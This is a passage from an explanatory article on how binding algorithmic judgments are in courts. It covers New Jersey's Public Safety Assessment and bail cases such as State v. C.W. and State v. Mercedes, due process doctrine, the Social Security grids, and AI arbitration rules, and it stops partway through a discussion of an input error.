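# Binding and advisory algorithmic judgments in court

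## How an algorithm's output reaches a judge

An algorithmic judgment is a computer system's output that indicates how a court should decide a case or one question within it. American judges have used such outputs for years when deciding whether to release people before trial, and courts in China use software that suggests sentences and helps to draft judgments. The law can treat the output as advice that the judge may ignore, or as a ruling that stands unless the judge has a legally accepted reason to set it aside. There are also workable rules in between, and the choice of rule matters most when the judge thinks the output is wrong.

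In January 2017, New Jersey prosecutors asked a judge to keep a twenty-year-old man, C.W., in jail until his trial for attempted sexual assault of a child. A scoring tool had put him at 1 out of 6 for the risk of missing court and 2 out of 6 for the risk of new crime, yet the report that came with the scores recommended against release. The judge released him on conditions. On appeal, in *State of New Jersey v. C.W.*, Judge Sabatino (2017) found that the first judge had not specifically explained why he or she rejected the recommendation, although the statute required a written explanation.

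Under a stricter law, the recommendation would be the ruling unless the judge had a good enough reason to override it. A judge who has read the file and heard both lawyers might simply see the risk differently. Whether that is a good enough reason depends on whether the judge disagrees with an estimate of risk or with a policy about how much risk to tolerate. The report on C.W. contained both an estimate and a policy.

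### Nine facts, two scores and a flag

The tool in C.W.'s case was the Public Safety Assessment (PSA). The Laura and John Arnold Foundation, a private philanthropy, developed it to help courts decide, shortly after an arrest, whether to release the defendant until trial and on what conditions. New Jersey has used it statewide since January 2017, when the state largely gave up cash bail.

The PSA is a fairly simple tool, though people often discuss it under the heading of artificial intelligence. According to *Man and Machine* (Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, 2026), a review of research on AI and judicial decisions, the PSA's weights appear to come from logistic regression, an old statistical method for estimating the odds of a yes-or-no outcome, with the results rounded to whole numbers.

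The process starts with a records search. Advancing Pretrial Policy and Research (APPR) publishes guidance on the tool, and its *Pretrial Readiness* explains that in most places staff search local databases for nine facts about the defendant. In New Jersey, the police enter the defendant's fingerprints and software gathers the facts from police and court records. Each fact counts toward one or more of three predictions, which APPR's *How the PSA Works* lays out as follows.

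| Recorded fact | Missing court | New arrest | New violent arrest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Age at current arrest | | Yes | Only if 20 or younger and the current offense is violent |
| Current offense is violent | | | Yes |
| Another charge pending at the time of arrest | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Prior misdemeanor conviction | Yes, as "any prior conviction" | Yes | Yes, as "any prior conviction" |
| Prior felony conviction | Yes, as "any prior conviction" | Yes | Yes, as "any prior conviction" |
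| Prior violent conviction | | Yes | Yes |
| Missed court in the past two years | Yes | Yes | |
| Missed court more than two years ago | Yes | | |
| Prior sentence to incarceration | | Yes | |

The outcomes are defined narrowly. "Failure to appear" means that the person missed a pretrial hearing and the court issued a warrant or took a similar step. "New criminal arrest" means an arrest while on release, including one by citation or summons, whether or not the person is guilty.

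Each fact carries a fixed number of points, more where its statistical link to the outcome is stronger. Totals can range from 0 to 7 for missing court, 0 to 13 for new crime and 0 to 7 for new violent crime, according to a Stanford Law School fact sheet (2019). The software converts the first two totals to scales of 1 to 6 and the third to a flag, present or absent. APPR's *PSA Requirements* (2022) prohibits scoring by hand, to avoid human error, and prohibits merging the three results into one number. Every report must also show the person's result on each of the nine factors, so a defense lawyer can see if it wrongly lists a missed hearing.

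A score describes a group of people. In its 2026 answers to legislators' budget questions, the New Jersey Judiciary gave averages for defendants released in the court years 2021 to 2023. Fewer than 12 percent of those who scored 1 for new crime were charged again before trial, against more than 61 percent of those who scored 6. The flag separated people less sharply, with more than 17 percent of flagged defendants facing a new violent charge, compared with about 8 percent of the rest. The scores therefore sort people by risk, but most flagged defendants faced no new violent charge. The figures also cover only people who were out of jail, often under supervision, so they cannot show what detained defendants would have done.

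As Sabatino noted, the PSA has no input for a juvenile record, the strength of the evidence, charges in another state, drug dependence or mental illness. C.W. had spent years in juvenile confinement, but this did not affect his scores.

### From the scores to a recommendation

APPR requires each jurisdiction to write its own policy matching scores to release conditions before it starts using the tool, because a score of 4 does not itself indicate whether to release the defendant. New Jersey's policy, the New Jersey Judiciary's *Pretrial Release Recommendation Decision Making Framework (DMF)* (2024), is a twelve-step procedure, and much of it concerns the charge.

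The early steps check for murder, other charges that carry life imprisonment, and a list of gun offenses. Any of these produces "No Release Recommended" regardless of the scores. Next, a 6 on either scale provisionally leads to the same recommendation, as does a violence flag combined with a current violent charge. Another list of charges, including carjacking, sexual assault and first-degree robbery, also produces "No Release Recommended" regardless of the scores. Defendants with two earlier arrests whose cases were both still open at the time of the new offense also get a provisional recommendation against release.

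Only the remaining defendants reach the grid, where the two scores together determine a level of supervision. The lowest level is release on one's own recognizance, a promise to return, with automated reminders of court dates. Monitoring level 1 adds a phone call each month, level 2 adds a monthly meeting, and level 3 requires a call and a meeting every other week. The next level adds home detention or electronic monitoring to level 3. A charge under the No Early Release Act, a statute that delays parole for serious crimes, then moves the recommendation up one level, and certain weapons charges move it up one more. Finally, if the law does not allow detention for the charge, a recommendation against release drops to level 3.

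Two people whose identical scores place them at level 1 on the grid can still receive different recommendations because of their charges. If one is charged with unlawful handgun possession and with a No Early Release Act offense that is on none of the earlier lists, that person's recommendation rises to level 3. The other, who faces neither charge, stays at level 1. If the second person were charged with carjacking, the recommendation would be against release.

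### Prediction, recommendation and ruling

A prediction is an estimate of a fact or a future event, such as the chance that a defendant will miss court. Later events can support it or count against it. A recommendation names an action, so somebody has already decided how much risk is acceptable and for which charges. A ruling is the decision that changes the defendant's legal position.

Dyevre and Shahvaroughi write the software's prediction as f(X), where X stands for the recorded facts, and the judge's own prediction as g(X, U, ε). U covers what the judge can learn and the software cannot, such as remorse or a gang tattoo, and ε is noise, such as the judge's fatigue or the defendant's manner. The decision, D, comes afterwards and may rest on considerations other than prediction, such as deterrence and retribution. A judge who departs from the software's prediction because of U may well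 improve on it, but one who departs because of ε probably makes things worse. The two can look the same from outside the courtroom, which is one argument for requiring judges to give reasons.

Even the label "high risk" goes beyond prediction, because somebody has to choose the probability at which it begins. Lowering that threshold applies the label to more people who would have been arrested again, but also to more who would not. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi call the choice of threshold normative rather than empirical. Kentucky requires labels like these, so it uses a version of the PSA that gives risk levels such as low, moderate and high.

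In 2022, New Jersey's legislature required the Pretrial Services Program, the court staff who carry out the assessment, to recommend against release for certain gun charges. This explicit policy choice changed the recommendations but left the scores the same.

In New Jersey, the judge still decides whether to detain a defendant, but may do so only if the prosecutor asks. Without that request, the court must release the defendant even if the report recommends against it. In the year to June 2025, the New Jersey Judiciary counted 146 charges under those gun statutes where the form of the complaint made detention possible. Judges detained the defendant in 74 of these, about half. The Judiciary did not know how often prosecutors had asked for detention, so the count cannot show how often judges disagreed with the recommendation. It does show that a recommendation against release does not by itself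 result in detention. If a law made the recommendation binding, every policy choice made by the framework's drafters would carry into the ruling.

### Systems that draft the judgment

A language model is a program that has learned from very large amounts of text to continue a passage piece by piece. A court can give it pleadings, witness statements and statutes, and it can return a draft judgment with findings, reasons and an order in the form a judge would sign. The draft combines prediction and recommendation in a single text worded as a ruling, whereas the PSA takes in nine facts and returns two numbers and a flag.

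Chinese courts use AI on a large scale. Blavatnik School of Government's *China* (2025), part of an Oxford survey of AI in criminal justice, describes a system at the Hainan High People's Court that extracts the key facts of a case and helps draft the written judgment, reportedly cutting the time this takes by 70 percent. Shanghai's "206 System" recommends applicable law and sentences. In 2024 a court in Shenzhen launched a trial assistant built on the AI model of the Supreme People's Court, the country's highest. The Supreme People's Court wanted every Chinese court to use AI by the end of 2025, and wants AI to support the whole judicial process by 2030. Official policy describes all of these systems as assistance and leaves the decision to the judge, but the Hainan figure doesn't show how much of each draft the judges rewrote.

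The reasons in a machine-drafted judgment need more caution than a PSA score does. The PSA's table of points fully explains the score, and anyone who has the nine facts can check the result. A language model generates its stated reasons in the same way as the rest of the text, so a paragraph on why a witness is unreliable may read well without describing what produced the conclusion. The model can also produce different drafts from the same file on different runs. *Challenging the Machine* (Landau, Dempsey and colleagues, 2024), a set of recommendations for United States government systems, would treat that as disqualifying, because it holds that a person can contest a decision only if the same inputs give the same output at the time of the challenge. It therefore calls for agencies to keep records of the exact version they used.

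### What due process requires

Due process means the procedures that the state owes a person before it takes liberty, property or another protected interest. In the United States, the Fifth and Fourteenth Amendments require it. The Supreme Court set out its main parts in *Goldberg v. Kelly* (1970). New York City had been stopping welfare payments after a review on paper and offering a full hearing only later. The Court, in an opinion by Justice Brennan, held that the city had to hear recipients before stopping their payments.

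- **Notice.** The person learns in time what the state proposes to do and why.
- **A hearing.** The person can present evidence and arguments, question adverse witnesses and bring a lawyer. For welfare recipients this had to happen orally, because many could not write effectively.
- **A neutral decision-maker.** Whoever decides must be impartial and must not have taken part in the decision under review.
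- **Reasons.** The decision must rest on the law and on the evidence from the hearing. The decision-maker should state the reasons and the evidence, though a full opinion is unnecessary.

The right to appeal usually comes from a statute and lets a higher body correct the result. Without reasons for the decision, a reviewing court has little to check.

A defendant needs to know more when software is involved. Landau and colleagues list several ways an automated decision can go wrong: poor training data, program rules that do not match the law, false information about the individual, an official who misreads the output, and the errors that any probabilistic tool makes even when everything works. A notice that mentions only an unfavorable assessment would not help a defendant tell these apart. New Jersey partly addresses this problem. Its courts read the PSA results aloud, according to the New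 Jersey Judiciary's public brochure *Criminal Justice Reform in New Jersey* (2023).

Not every decision calls for the full set of procedures. The test for how much is due comes from Justice Powell (1976), in *Mathews v. Eldridge*, whose opinion for the Supreme Court names three factors to weigh:

1. the private interest that the state's action affects;
2. the risk that the existing procedures will take that interest away by mistake, and the probable value of additional safeguards;
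3. the government's interest, including the cost and administrative burden of those safeguards.

Eldridge had been receiving Social Security disability benefits. A state agency collected medical reports, told him by letter that his disability had ended, considered his written reply and stopped the payments. He could have an oral hearing only afterwards. On the first factor, the Court accepted that the wait could exceed a year and cause real hardship, but noted that disability benefits, unlike welfare, did not depend on need and that a claimant who won would receive back pay. On the second, it reasoned that the question was mainly medical, that doctors' reports suited a written exchange, and that claimants could see the file and answer it. The parties put the reversal rate on appeal anywhere from 3.3 to 58.6 percent, depending on which cases they counted, and the Court declined to treat the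 figures as controlling. On the third, it found that earlier hearings would cost money, including benefits paid to ineligible people in the meantime. The Court ruled against Eldridge. Brennan, dissenting, pointed to indications that Eldridge's family had lost their home to foreclosure and their furniture to repossession, and that parents and children were sleeping in one bed.

Powell also wrote that the risk of error in "the generality of cases, not the rare exceptions" should shape procedural rules. A government with an accurate tool could therefore argue for weaker procedural protections, even though the person before the court may be one of the exceptions.

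A federal appeals court later applied the same test to New Jersey's bail system in *Brittan Holland v. Kelly Rosen*, a 2018 opinion by Judge Ambro. The court considered the risk of error low because a defendant facing detention has a lawyer, can testify and cross-examine witnesses, sees much of the prosecution's evidence and, if the judge orders detention, receives written findings and a fast appeal. Most of those protections work by persuading a judge, so they help little if the judge cannot depart from the recommendation.

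## Degrees of binding force

A judge's freedom to depart from an output is a matter of degree. Six rules cover the range, from the weakest to the strongest:

1. The judge may ignore the output. Failing to read it is not an error.
2. The judge must consider the output, but may then reject it without giving a reason.
3. The judge may reject the output for any reason but must state that reason. This is comply-or-explain, and the judge in C.W.'s case had a duty of this kind.
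4. The judge must follow the output unless there is a legally sufficient reason to override it, meaning a reason that the governing rule accepts and that a reviewing court can check. Such an output is presumptively binding.
5. The output binds unless a party asks for a human. A party who asks in time gets a fresh decision from a judge and does not have to say why.
6. The output is conclusive. No judge can displace it in the individual case, although a court may still be able to strike down the law that gives it this force.

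An output is advisory if the judge may ignore it or need only consider it.

Suppose that software recommends detention, but the defendant's mother testifies that she will drive him to every hearing, and the judge believes her and wants to release him. If the judge may ignore the output, the defendant is released and the order need not mention the software. If the judge has a duty to consider the output, the judge must look at the recommendation first. Under comply-or-explain, the judge must also briefly explain in writing that the mother will drive him. If the output is presumptively binding, the judge can release him only if the law accepts family support as a ground for override. Under the opt-out rule (number 5), the judge hears the mother only if somebody asked for a judge. If the output is conclusive, the defendant stays in jail regardless of her testimony.

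The place of the opt-out rule in this order is debatable. The output is very weak if a party opts out, because it drops out of the case, but otherwise it is final without a judge having looked at the file. It ranks above a presumptively binding output here because the latter still goes to a judge in every case, and the judge may notice a problem that the parties missed. The ranking depends heavily on why people do not opt out, since some will be content with the result but others will not have understood the notice.

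### Three questions that place a system

Statutes and court rules seldom use these labels, and an output that the law calls a "recommendation" can carry considerable force. A more reliable test of that force is what happens if the judge says nothing about the output, whether disagreement alone is enough to reject it, and who reviews an override and how closely.

| Rule | If the judge says nothing about the output | Is mere disagreement enough? | Review of an override |
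|---|---|---|---|
| May ignore | The judge's own ruling stands | Yes | Only the ordinary appeal against the ruling |
| Must consider | The ruling stands if the judge did consider the output | Yes | A higher court can check that the judge considered it |
| Comply-or-explain | A departure is defective and can go back for reasons | Yes, once stated | A higher court checks that the judge gave a reason |
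| Presumptively binding | The output becomes the ruling | No | A higher court checks that the reason is legally sufficient |
| Binding unless a party asks | The output becomes the ruling if nobody asks | Not for the judge, but a party needs no reason to ask | Ordinary appeal against the judge's fresh decision |
| Conclusive | The output is the ruling | No | There is no override to review |

The biggest step is from comply-or-explain to presumptively binding. A judge who writes "I think he is less dangerous than the score suggests" has satisfied a comply-or-explain rule, but that sentence may do nothing to rebut a presumptively binding score.

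The strictness of appellate review can change how binding an algorithm's output is, even if the statute stays the same. If appeal judges in a comply-or-explain system begin to reverse rulings because they find the stated reasons weak, trial judges will learn which reasons survive, and the recommendation will bind them unless they have one of those reasons. Review can also make an output less binding. If the law demands a legally sufficient reason for rejecting the output but the appeal court corrects only clear errors, a trial judge can reject it for a weak reason, and the output becomes easier to reject than the statute suggests. These shifts are harder to spot than an open change in the rule, such as the Supreme Court's 2005 decision that made the federal sentencing guidelines advisory.

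An algorithmic judgment can bind a judge on one issue without binding them on another. A law could require a judge to treat a score as the correct measure of a defendant's risk, but leave the judge free to decide whether that risk is acceptable.

### What a four-point spectrum leaves out

*The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations* (Albright 2025), an economic study of bail in Kentucky, sorts decision systems into four settings by how much they rely on algorithms. Humans get no information from an algorithm in the first setting, predictions in the second, and both predictions and recommendations in the third. In the fourth, rules based on an algorithm dictate the outcome. *Who decides?* (McKay 2025), an article for the Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis, presents the same spectrum to general readers. McKay observes that the two ends attract most of the scrutiny, although the middle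 settings are common in high-stakes decisions.

The first three settings differ in what the human receives, and only the last changes what the human is free to do. A recommendation that the judge may ignore therefore falls in the same setting as one that the judge must answer in writing. Albright notes that Kentucky's 2011 policy obliged judges to consider the predictions, yet it is grouped with systems that impose no such duty.

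A presumptively binding recommendation does not fit neatly anywhere on this spectrum. It resembles the third setting because a human still makes the final decision. But in most cases the judge has no accepted reason to depart from the recommendation, so it determines the outcome, as in the fourth setting.

Albright's study set out to separate the effect of adding a recommendation from the effect of a prediction, so the missing distinctions are not a defect in it. Judges kept the final say throughout. The distinctions matter a great deal to someone drafting a statute, though, because they determine what a defense lawyer has to prove and what an appeal court can correct.

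### Presumptions, precedents and magistrate judges

Several existing legal devices resemble a presumptively binding output. The closest in name is the evidentiary presumption, a rule that a court assumes a fact until someone produces contrary evidence. For example, American courts presume that a properly addressed and stamped letter reached the addressee. In federal civil cases, Rule 301 of the Federal Rules of Evidence generally requires the party disputing the presumed fact to produce evidence against it. The burden of persuasion, which determines who loses if the evidence is evenly balanced, stays with the same party.

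An evidentiary presumption shifts a burden between the parties. If the law presumes that a mailed letter arrived and the addressee testifies that it didn't, the judge or jury weighs the testimony and decides. A presumptively binding output restricts the judge. Even if the defendant's evidence completely convinces the judge, the judge must follow the output unless the facts proved are a legally sufficient reason to depart from it. A legislature could combine the two devices by making the output presumptively binding and requiring the defendant to prove the reason for departing from it, which would be considerably harsher than either device alone.

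Precedent resembles an algorithmic output that a judge may override only for a sufficient reason. A trial judge who thinks a higher court's decision is wrong must still apply it, unless the judge can distinguish the case by pointing to a relevant difference in the facts. However, a precedent settles a point of law that the judge must then apply to the person in the courtroom, whereas an algorithmic judgment is already about that person's case. Precedents also usually come with written reasons, which lawyers use to argue about how far the decision reaches. A risk score is the result of a calculation and comes with no such legal reasoning.

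The third device involves a human adviser, the magistrate judge, whom the judges of a federal district court appoint to help with their work. A magistrate judge may hold a hearing on a matter such as a motion to suppress evidence and then write a recommendation. Under section 636 of title 28 of the United States Code, a party has fourteen days to object, and the district judge must decide afresh any parts the party disputes. The district judge may accept, reject or change the recommendation. Disagreement alone is enough reason to reject it, so the recommendation is not presumptively binding.

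A magistrate judge's report has much more force if nobody objects to it. In *Thomas v. Arn* (1985), the Supreme Court held that the Federal Magistrates Act does not require the district judge to review a report if no party objects, and that an appeal court may refuse to hear a party who failed to object. This resembles the opt-out rule, except that the district judge still enters the order and may review the report without being asked. A fresh decision also does not always require a fresh hearing. In *United States v. Raddatz* (1980), the Court allowed a district judge to reconsider a magistrate judge's findings on witness credibility without hearing the witnesses again. Anyone who promises litigants "a human on request" would need to specify whether the human will listen to them or only read the file.

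The same statute gives magistrate judges' decisions more force in many smaller pretrial matters, such as disputes over documents. The magistrate judge makes an order, and the district judge may set it aside only if it is clearly erroneous or contrary to law, which comes close to presumptive binding force. An adviser's job title or a program's name is therefore not enough to determine how much force its conclusions have.

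### The Social Security grids

The scale is harder to apply when only part of a decision is binding. The U.S. Supreme Court considered a system of this kind in *Heckler v. Campbell* (1983). Carmen Campbell, a hotel maid, applied for disability benefits in 1979 because of a back condition and high blood pressure. To qualify, she had to be unable to do her old job or any other job that existed in significant numbers in the national economy.

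Until 1978, officials relied on vocational experts to testify about whether suitable jobs existed, and critics complained that the experts treated similar claimants differently. The government then issued tables, usually called the grids. For each combination of physical ability, age, education and work experience they cover, the grids direct a conclusion about whether the claimant can find work. An administrative law judge, who hears cases within the agency, found that Campbell was 52, had a limited education, had done unskilled work and could still do "light work," which involves lifting up to 20 pounds. Under the grids, these findings meant that she was not disabled.

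A federal appeals court reversed because the agency had not identified particular jobs that Campbell could do. The U.S. Supreme Court restored the agency's decision in another opinion by Justice Powell. He wrote that Campbell was entitled to a hearing on what she could do, because that was a matter of individual fact. But the jobs that existed in the economy were the same for everybody, so the agency could settle that question once, by regulation, instead of arguing it at every hearing. The agency had received about 2.3 million disability claims in a single year, more than a quarter of a million of which needed a hearing.

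The grids are printed tables, but a computer could apply them without changing their content. They are conclusive on whether jobs exist for a person of a given description, so an administrative law judge who thinks the job market is worse than the table implies cannot act on that view. The grids do not settle whether that description fits the claimant. The regulations apply a grid rule only if it accurately describes the person's abilities and limitations, and they prohibit mechanical use of the age categories in borderline cases. The grids are therefore presumptively binding, and a poor fit between the table and the person is the legally sufficient reason for setting aside the directed answer.

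That reason is worth little if nobody checks whether the table fits the claimant. Brennan, who agreed with the result, pointed out that one doctor had limited Campbell to lifting 10 pounds and that she said several times at the hearing that she could not lift things. The administrative law judge never asked her how much she could lift. Justice Marshall, dissenting in part, added that nobody had told Campbell, who had no lawyer, that light work was the central issue or explained what it meant. The agency later found her disabled from January 1981, after considering severe emotional complications that the first hearing had not explored. The table may have been accurate about the jobs available but applied to someone it did not describe.

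*Heckler* gives only partial support to binding risk scores. The Court relied on the job question being general and on the agency having tested its answer in a public rulemaking. A score for the risk of missing court also rests on general facts about how often people with certain records fail to appear, but the court needs to know about one defendant. A statute that let a judge reject the score whenever it described the defendant poorly would be closer to the grids than one that made the score conclusive. The Court did not decide whether due process required more notice of the available jobs, because Campbell had not made that argument in the appeals court.

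### Arbitration by software

Arbitration is a private procedure in which the parties agree to have someone other than a court decide their dispute. The decision, called an award, binds them because they agreed to the procedure, and courts will normally enforce it. The scale has to be applied separately to the award's effect on the parties and the software's effect on the arbitrator, because an award can bind the parties completely even when the software's draft did not bind the arbitrator at all.

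The American Arbitration Association's *AI Led Arbitration Rules* (2026) create this combination. The Association, a large American arbitration provider, offers a system called the AI Arbitrator for disputes between two parties who both agree to use it. The parties file documents and comment on the system's summaries of their claims and evidence, and the software then drafts an award with brief reasons. A human arbitrator, whom the software selects from the Association's roster, reviews the draft, may approve, edit or rewrite any part of it, and signs the final award. The parties may also agree at the start that the award will be non-binding.

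Under the rules, the arbitrator has a duty to consider the AI's draft but may change it simply because they disagree with it. Nobody reviews an override. According to the American Arbitration Association's *AI Arbitrator* page, the parties never see the draft, so they cannot tell whether the arbitrator rewrote it or signed it unchanged. The service now covers commercial as well as construction disputes, but Quinn Emanuel's *The AI Arbitrator* (2026), a law firm's report, found that it had not produced an award as of March 2026, partly because both sides have to consent.

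According to LawNext's *Is Arbitrus.ai the First True AI Judge?* (2025), a startup launched Arbitrus.ai in early 2025, claiming the system could fully replace human arbitrators. In *We Built Judge.AI. And You Should Buy It*, two of the company's leaders and a co-author (Gandall, Kieffaber and McLaren, 2025) base their legal case on the Federal Arbitration Act, which makes written arbitration agreements enforceable and upholds the parties' chosen method of appointing an arbitrator. They accept that no one will hand the federal courts to one machine, and expect adoption to begin with private contracts.

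Under version 1.1 of the rules that Fortuna Arbitration (2025), the company, wrote for the system, the software issues the ruling. A human agent signs the award "on behalf of Arbitrus.ai." The company may have a person check the software's work first, but must do so only for certain rulings, such as a dismissal. A losing party can appeal to the company's own committee, which may hear the case itself or assign a human arbitrator, on a short list of grounds:

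- The software did not follow the procedural rules.
- It invented a case or a fact, and the falsehood could have changed the outcome or would seriously harm public policy. The reviewer looks at this afresh.
- It relied on a legal rule that has nothing to do with the dispute, or on a source unrelated to the rule. Here the reviewer asks only whether there was an abuse of discretion, a standard that leaves reasonable judgment calls alone.

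Mere disagreement with the software's decision is not a ground for appeal. In the rules' example, the software decides from a video that someone broke a vase, although the person's face is obscured, and that decision cannot be appealed on the ground that the video proves too little. Even a successful appeal cannot reverse the software on the merits. The reviewer can order a retrial, but the rules do not assign that retrial to a human. The software's decision therefore has the strongest form of presumptive binding force, very close to conclusive, because a human can reject it but cannot replace it with a better one.

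The appeal is also weak in practice because the Fortuna Arbitration rules do not require the software to give reasons unless the parties asked for them in writing beforehand or the arbitrator thinks them appropriate. A party who receives an award without reasons has no citations to check, and so has little chance of discovering an invented one.

Both providers require a human signature, yet their systems are near opposite ends of the scale of binding force. The signature shows who takes formal responsibility for the award, but the force of the system's output depends on whether the signer was free to write a different award.

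Consent also limits what an arbitrator may hand over to software. In April 2026 the Superior Court of Quebec annulled an award that had dismissed a claim for about 1.2 million Canadian dollars as too late. Legal authorities that AI had made up were central to the arbitrator's reasoning, and he had not checked them. *When AI Hallucinates the Law* (Lapierre, Rollat and Byk Giroux, 2026) reports that the court held he had "delegated part of his decision-making power." *ARIHQ v Santé Québec*, a Wolters Kluwer commentary on the case, explains that parties who choose an arbitrator are entitled to a decision from that person, though the use of AI does not by itself invalidate an award.

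On that reasoning, a party to an American Arbitration Association case might object if the human signed the draft without reviewing it, since the parties had agreed to a review. Without the draft, it would be difficult to prove that the human had not reviewed it. A party who had agreed to Arbitrus.ai could not make the same objection and would have to argue instead that the law does not allow software to arbitrate. Neither argument helps much in a criminal court, where the defendant has not agreed to let software decide and a binding output therefore needs some authority other than consent.

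## When a recommendation can justify a decision by itself: New Jersey bail

The scale of binding force measures how free a judge is to reject an output, but not what the judge may do after accepting it. An output is sufficient if a judge may base a decision on it without any other evidence. An output carries a duty to answer if a judge who rejects it must explain why. People may call an output "binding" for either reason, but the two properties are separate. For example, one eyewitness's testimony can be enough to support a finding, but the judge is still free to disbelieve it.

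From January 2017 to May 2018, a New Jersey judge could detain a defendant based on a recommendation against release alone, but had to explain in writing any decision to release the defendant despite it. This made detention easier to justify than release. The recommendation was still not presumptively binding, because a judge could depart from it without giving a reason from an approved list.

### Where the two powers came from

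New Jersey's Criminal Justice Reform Act presumes that defendants should be released before trial. A prosecutor who wants detention must prove by clear and convincing evidence that no conditions of release would reasonably ensure that the defendant comes to court, endangers nobody and does not obstruct the case. Clear and convincing evidence shows that a fact is highly probable, which is more than the ordinary civil standard requires but less than proof beyond a reasonable doubt. The Act presumes detention only for murder and crimes that carry life imprisonment.

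Section 2A:162-23 of the New Jersey Revised Statutes, *Notification to eligible defendant by court, conditions of release* (2021), requires a court to explain any order on release or its conditions that goes against the recommendation. The explanation must appear in the document that authorizes release. A judge who agrees that the defendant should be released but chooses a different level of monitoring must therefore explain that choice too.

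A court rule allowed a recommendation to justify a decision by itself. New Jersey Courts' *Report of the Supreme Court Committee on Criminal Practice* (2016) describes how a committee drafting rules for the new Act came to propose it. The committee worried about long hearings over serious violent charges, where it thought detention was likely anyway. It voted 18 to 8 to ask the legislature to presume detention for six more crimes, including first-degree robbery and carjacking. It decided against adding these presumptions by court rule, partly because the legislature had already considered which crimes to include and had chosen only two categories.

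The committee then voted 16 to 10 to propose Rule 3:4A(b)(5), which would let a judge treat a recommendation against release as prima facie evidence sufficient to overcome the presumption of release. Prima facie evidence is enough to support a finding if nothing outweighs it. The committee described the effect as "authorizing, but not requiring" detention, and acknowledged that the rule served the same goal as the statutory change it had requested. The state's framework already generally recommended against release for the six crimes, so the rule gave judges a way to detain people whom the Act presumed they would release. The state's Supreme Court adopted the rule over the objections of the Public Defender and the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU).

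Some judges used the new power. In an early case posted on the New Jersey Courts website, Judge McBride found that the recommendation was enough to overcome the presumption of release, though he also considered the charges and the evidence.

### *State v. C.W.*

The case of C.W., the young man with scores of 1 and 2, tested both powers in the Act's first weeks. The prosecutor argued that a recommendation to detain created a rebuttable presumption against release, so that C.W. would have to prove he was safe to release. The prosecutor withdrew the argument at the appeal hearing, but Sabatino rejected it anyway to guide other courts. Because the rule used the word "may," a judge could accept the recommendation as enough or demand more from the prosecutor, and the defendant did not have to disprove anything.

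But the judge could not ignore the recommendation. On January 31, 2017, the appeal court ordered the trial judge to supply the missing written reasons. In a statement that arrived two days later, the judge repeated that the prosecutor had not met the burden of proof and cited the low scores, but did not mention the recommendation. The appeal court sent the case back for reconsideration and left C.W. at home under electronic monitoring in the meantime. Its response suggests that judges do not meet their duty to answer the recommendation merely by stating that the prosecutor has not met the burden.

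Sabatino suspected that the report's wording had confused the judge. The report read "Release Not Recommended. If Released, Weekly Reporting + HD/EM," where HD/EM meant home detention and electronic monitoring. A reader could take these as two equally good options. The courts dropped the second sentence in March 2017.

A more serious problem was that the report did not explain how the recommendation was reached. C.W.'s lawyer and the ACLU argued that a sexual assault charge produced it automatically. At oral argument, neither the prosecutor nor the deputy attorney general knew whether this was true. Sabatino held that the judge had to give an explanation either way. That is a defensible reading of the statute, but it is hard to respond properly to a recommendation without knowing its basis, because one based on the charge alone calls for a different response from one based on the defendant's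 record.

The best arguments for detaining C.W. came from facts outside the scores. As a juvenile he had committed a similar offense and violated probation twice, and a separate assessment for sex offenders had placed him in the highest of three risk tiers. His low scores were also less reassuring than they looked, since he could hardly have missed court dates while confined for several years. But the tier needed checking too, because another appeal panel had ordered a partial reconsideration of it and neither lawyer had told the trial judge.

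Appeal courts in New Jersey review bail decisions for abuse of discretion, but Sabatino noted that a decision without adequate reasons generally loses the deference this standard provides. In *State v. Baker* (2017), the New Jersey Supreme Court also remanded a case for a written explanation, because the trial judge had departed from a recommendation to detain without giving one. The duty to answer thus let the prosecutor obtain reasons but did not require the judge to detain the defendant.

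### *State v. Mercedes and Travis*: the charge as evidence

Hassan Travis had no criminal record and scored 1 out of 6 on both scales. A man in Newark had reported that robbers took $25 and shot at him. Investigators matched fingerprints on the man's car to Travis, and the man later identified him from photographs. Travis turned himself in. He had a job and had lived in the county all his life. Pretrial services still recommended against release, because the framework did so for every first-degree robbery charge. The trial judge detained him, citing the recommendation as a prima facie case, as well as the violence of the offense, the evidence and his motive to flee.

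Travis argued that the rule allowed detention on the basis of a charge for which the Act presumed release. His appeal became moot when he pleaded guilty to a lesser robbery charge, but the New Jersey Supreme Court decided the question because it would keep arising. In *State v. Jonathan Mercedes* (2018), which covered both defendants' appeals, Chief Justice Rabner wrote that a recommendation based only on the type of charge cannot justify detention by itself unless the charge is one of the Act's own exceptions, murder or a crime that carries life imprisonment. Without that limit, a charge on the framework's list could lead to detention even though the legislature had left it off the statutory list.

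The reasoning is persuasive even apart from the wording of the Act. The judge already knew that Travis faced a robbery charge. Passing the charge through the framework added no information about him, but it made the charge look like evidence from a risk assessment, even though his actual risk scores pointed the other way.

The Court deleted the prima facie language from the rule. The new text directs judges to the factors in the Act, which include the offense, the strength of the evidence, the defendant's history and the recommendation itself. Prosecutors had asked to keep the old standard for recommendations based on high scores. The Court declined because applying different standards to different recommendations could cause confusion. It did not decide whether the Act would allow the prosecutors' approach, which is a harder question because a score of 6 for new crime does at least reflect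 the defendant's own record.

Judges may still rely heavily on the recommendation as part of a wider analysis. Detained defendants could ask to reopen their hearings only if the judge had relied solely on a charge-based recommendation. This probably helped few people, because the state said it routinely offered other evidence, and the Court thought the old wording "accomplishes little in practice."

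Detention became less common for a time. According to New Jersey Courts' *Report of the Reconvened Joint Committee on Criminal Justice* (June 2023), judges granted 59.3 percent of the detention motions they decided in 2017 and 49.6 percent in 2019. By 2022 the rate had risen to nearly 57 percent. The mix of cases and prosecutors' choices changed over these years, so the figures cannot isolate the effect of the rule.

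Justice Albin joined the decision but wrote separately. The recommendation could no longer justify detention by itself, but Albin noted that a judge who released someone like Travis would still have to explain departing from it, even though the recommendation conflicted with the Act's presumption of release. Albin called this a "lingering effect" and hoped the Court would revise the framework, which still has first-degree robbery on its list.

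### An input error in Mercedes's case

Jonathan Mercedes faced charges over a shooting in July 2017 and over heroin that police found on August 4 in a car he had been driving. Each case had its own risk assessment. In the shooting case, he scored 4 for risk of missing court and 4 for risk of new crime, with a flag for violence. In the drug case, he scored 5 for missing court and 6 for new crime, partly because the assessment counted the shooting as a "pending charge."

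That was a mistake, because under the tool's definition a charge normally counts as pending only if the defendant was already on release for it when the new offense took place. Police first arrested Mercedes for the shooting on August 4, the same day they found the heroin. The drug complaint gave the date of arrest as August 8, and the Supreme Court thought this might have caused the error.

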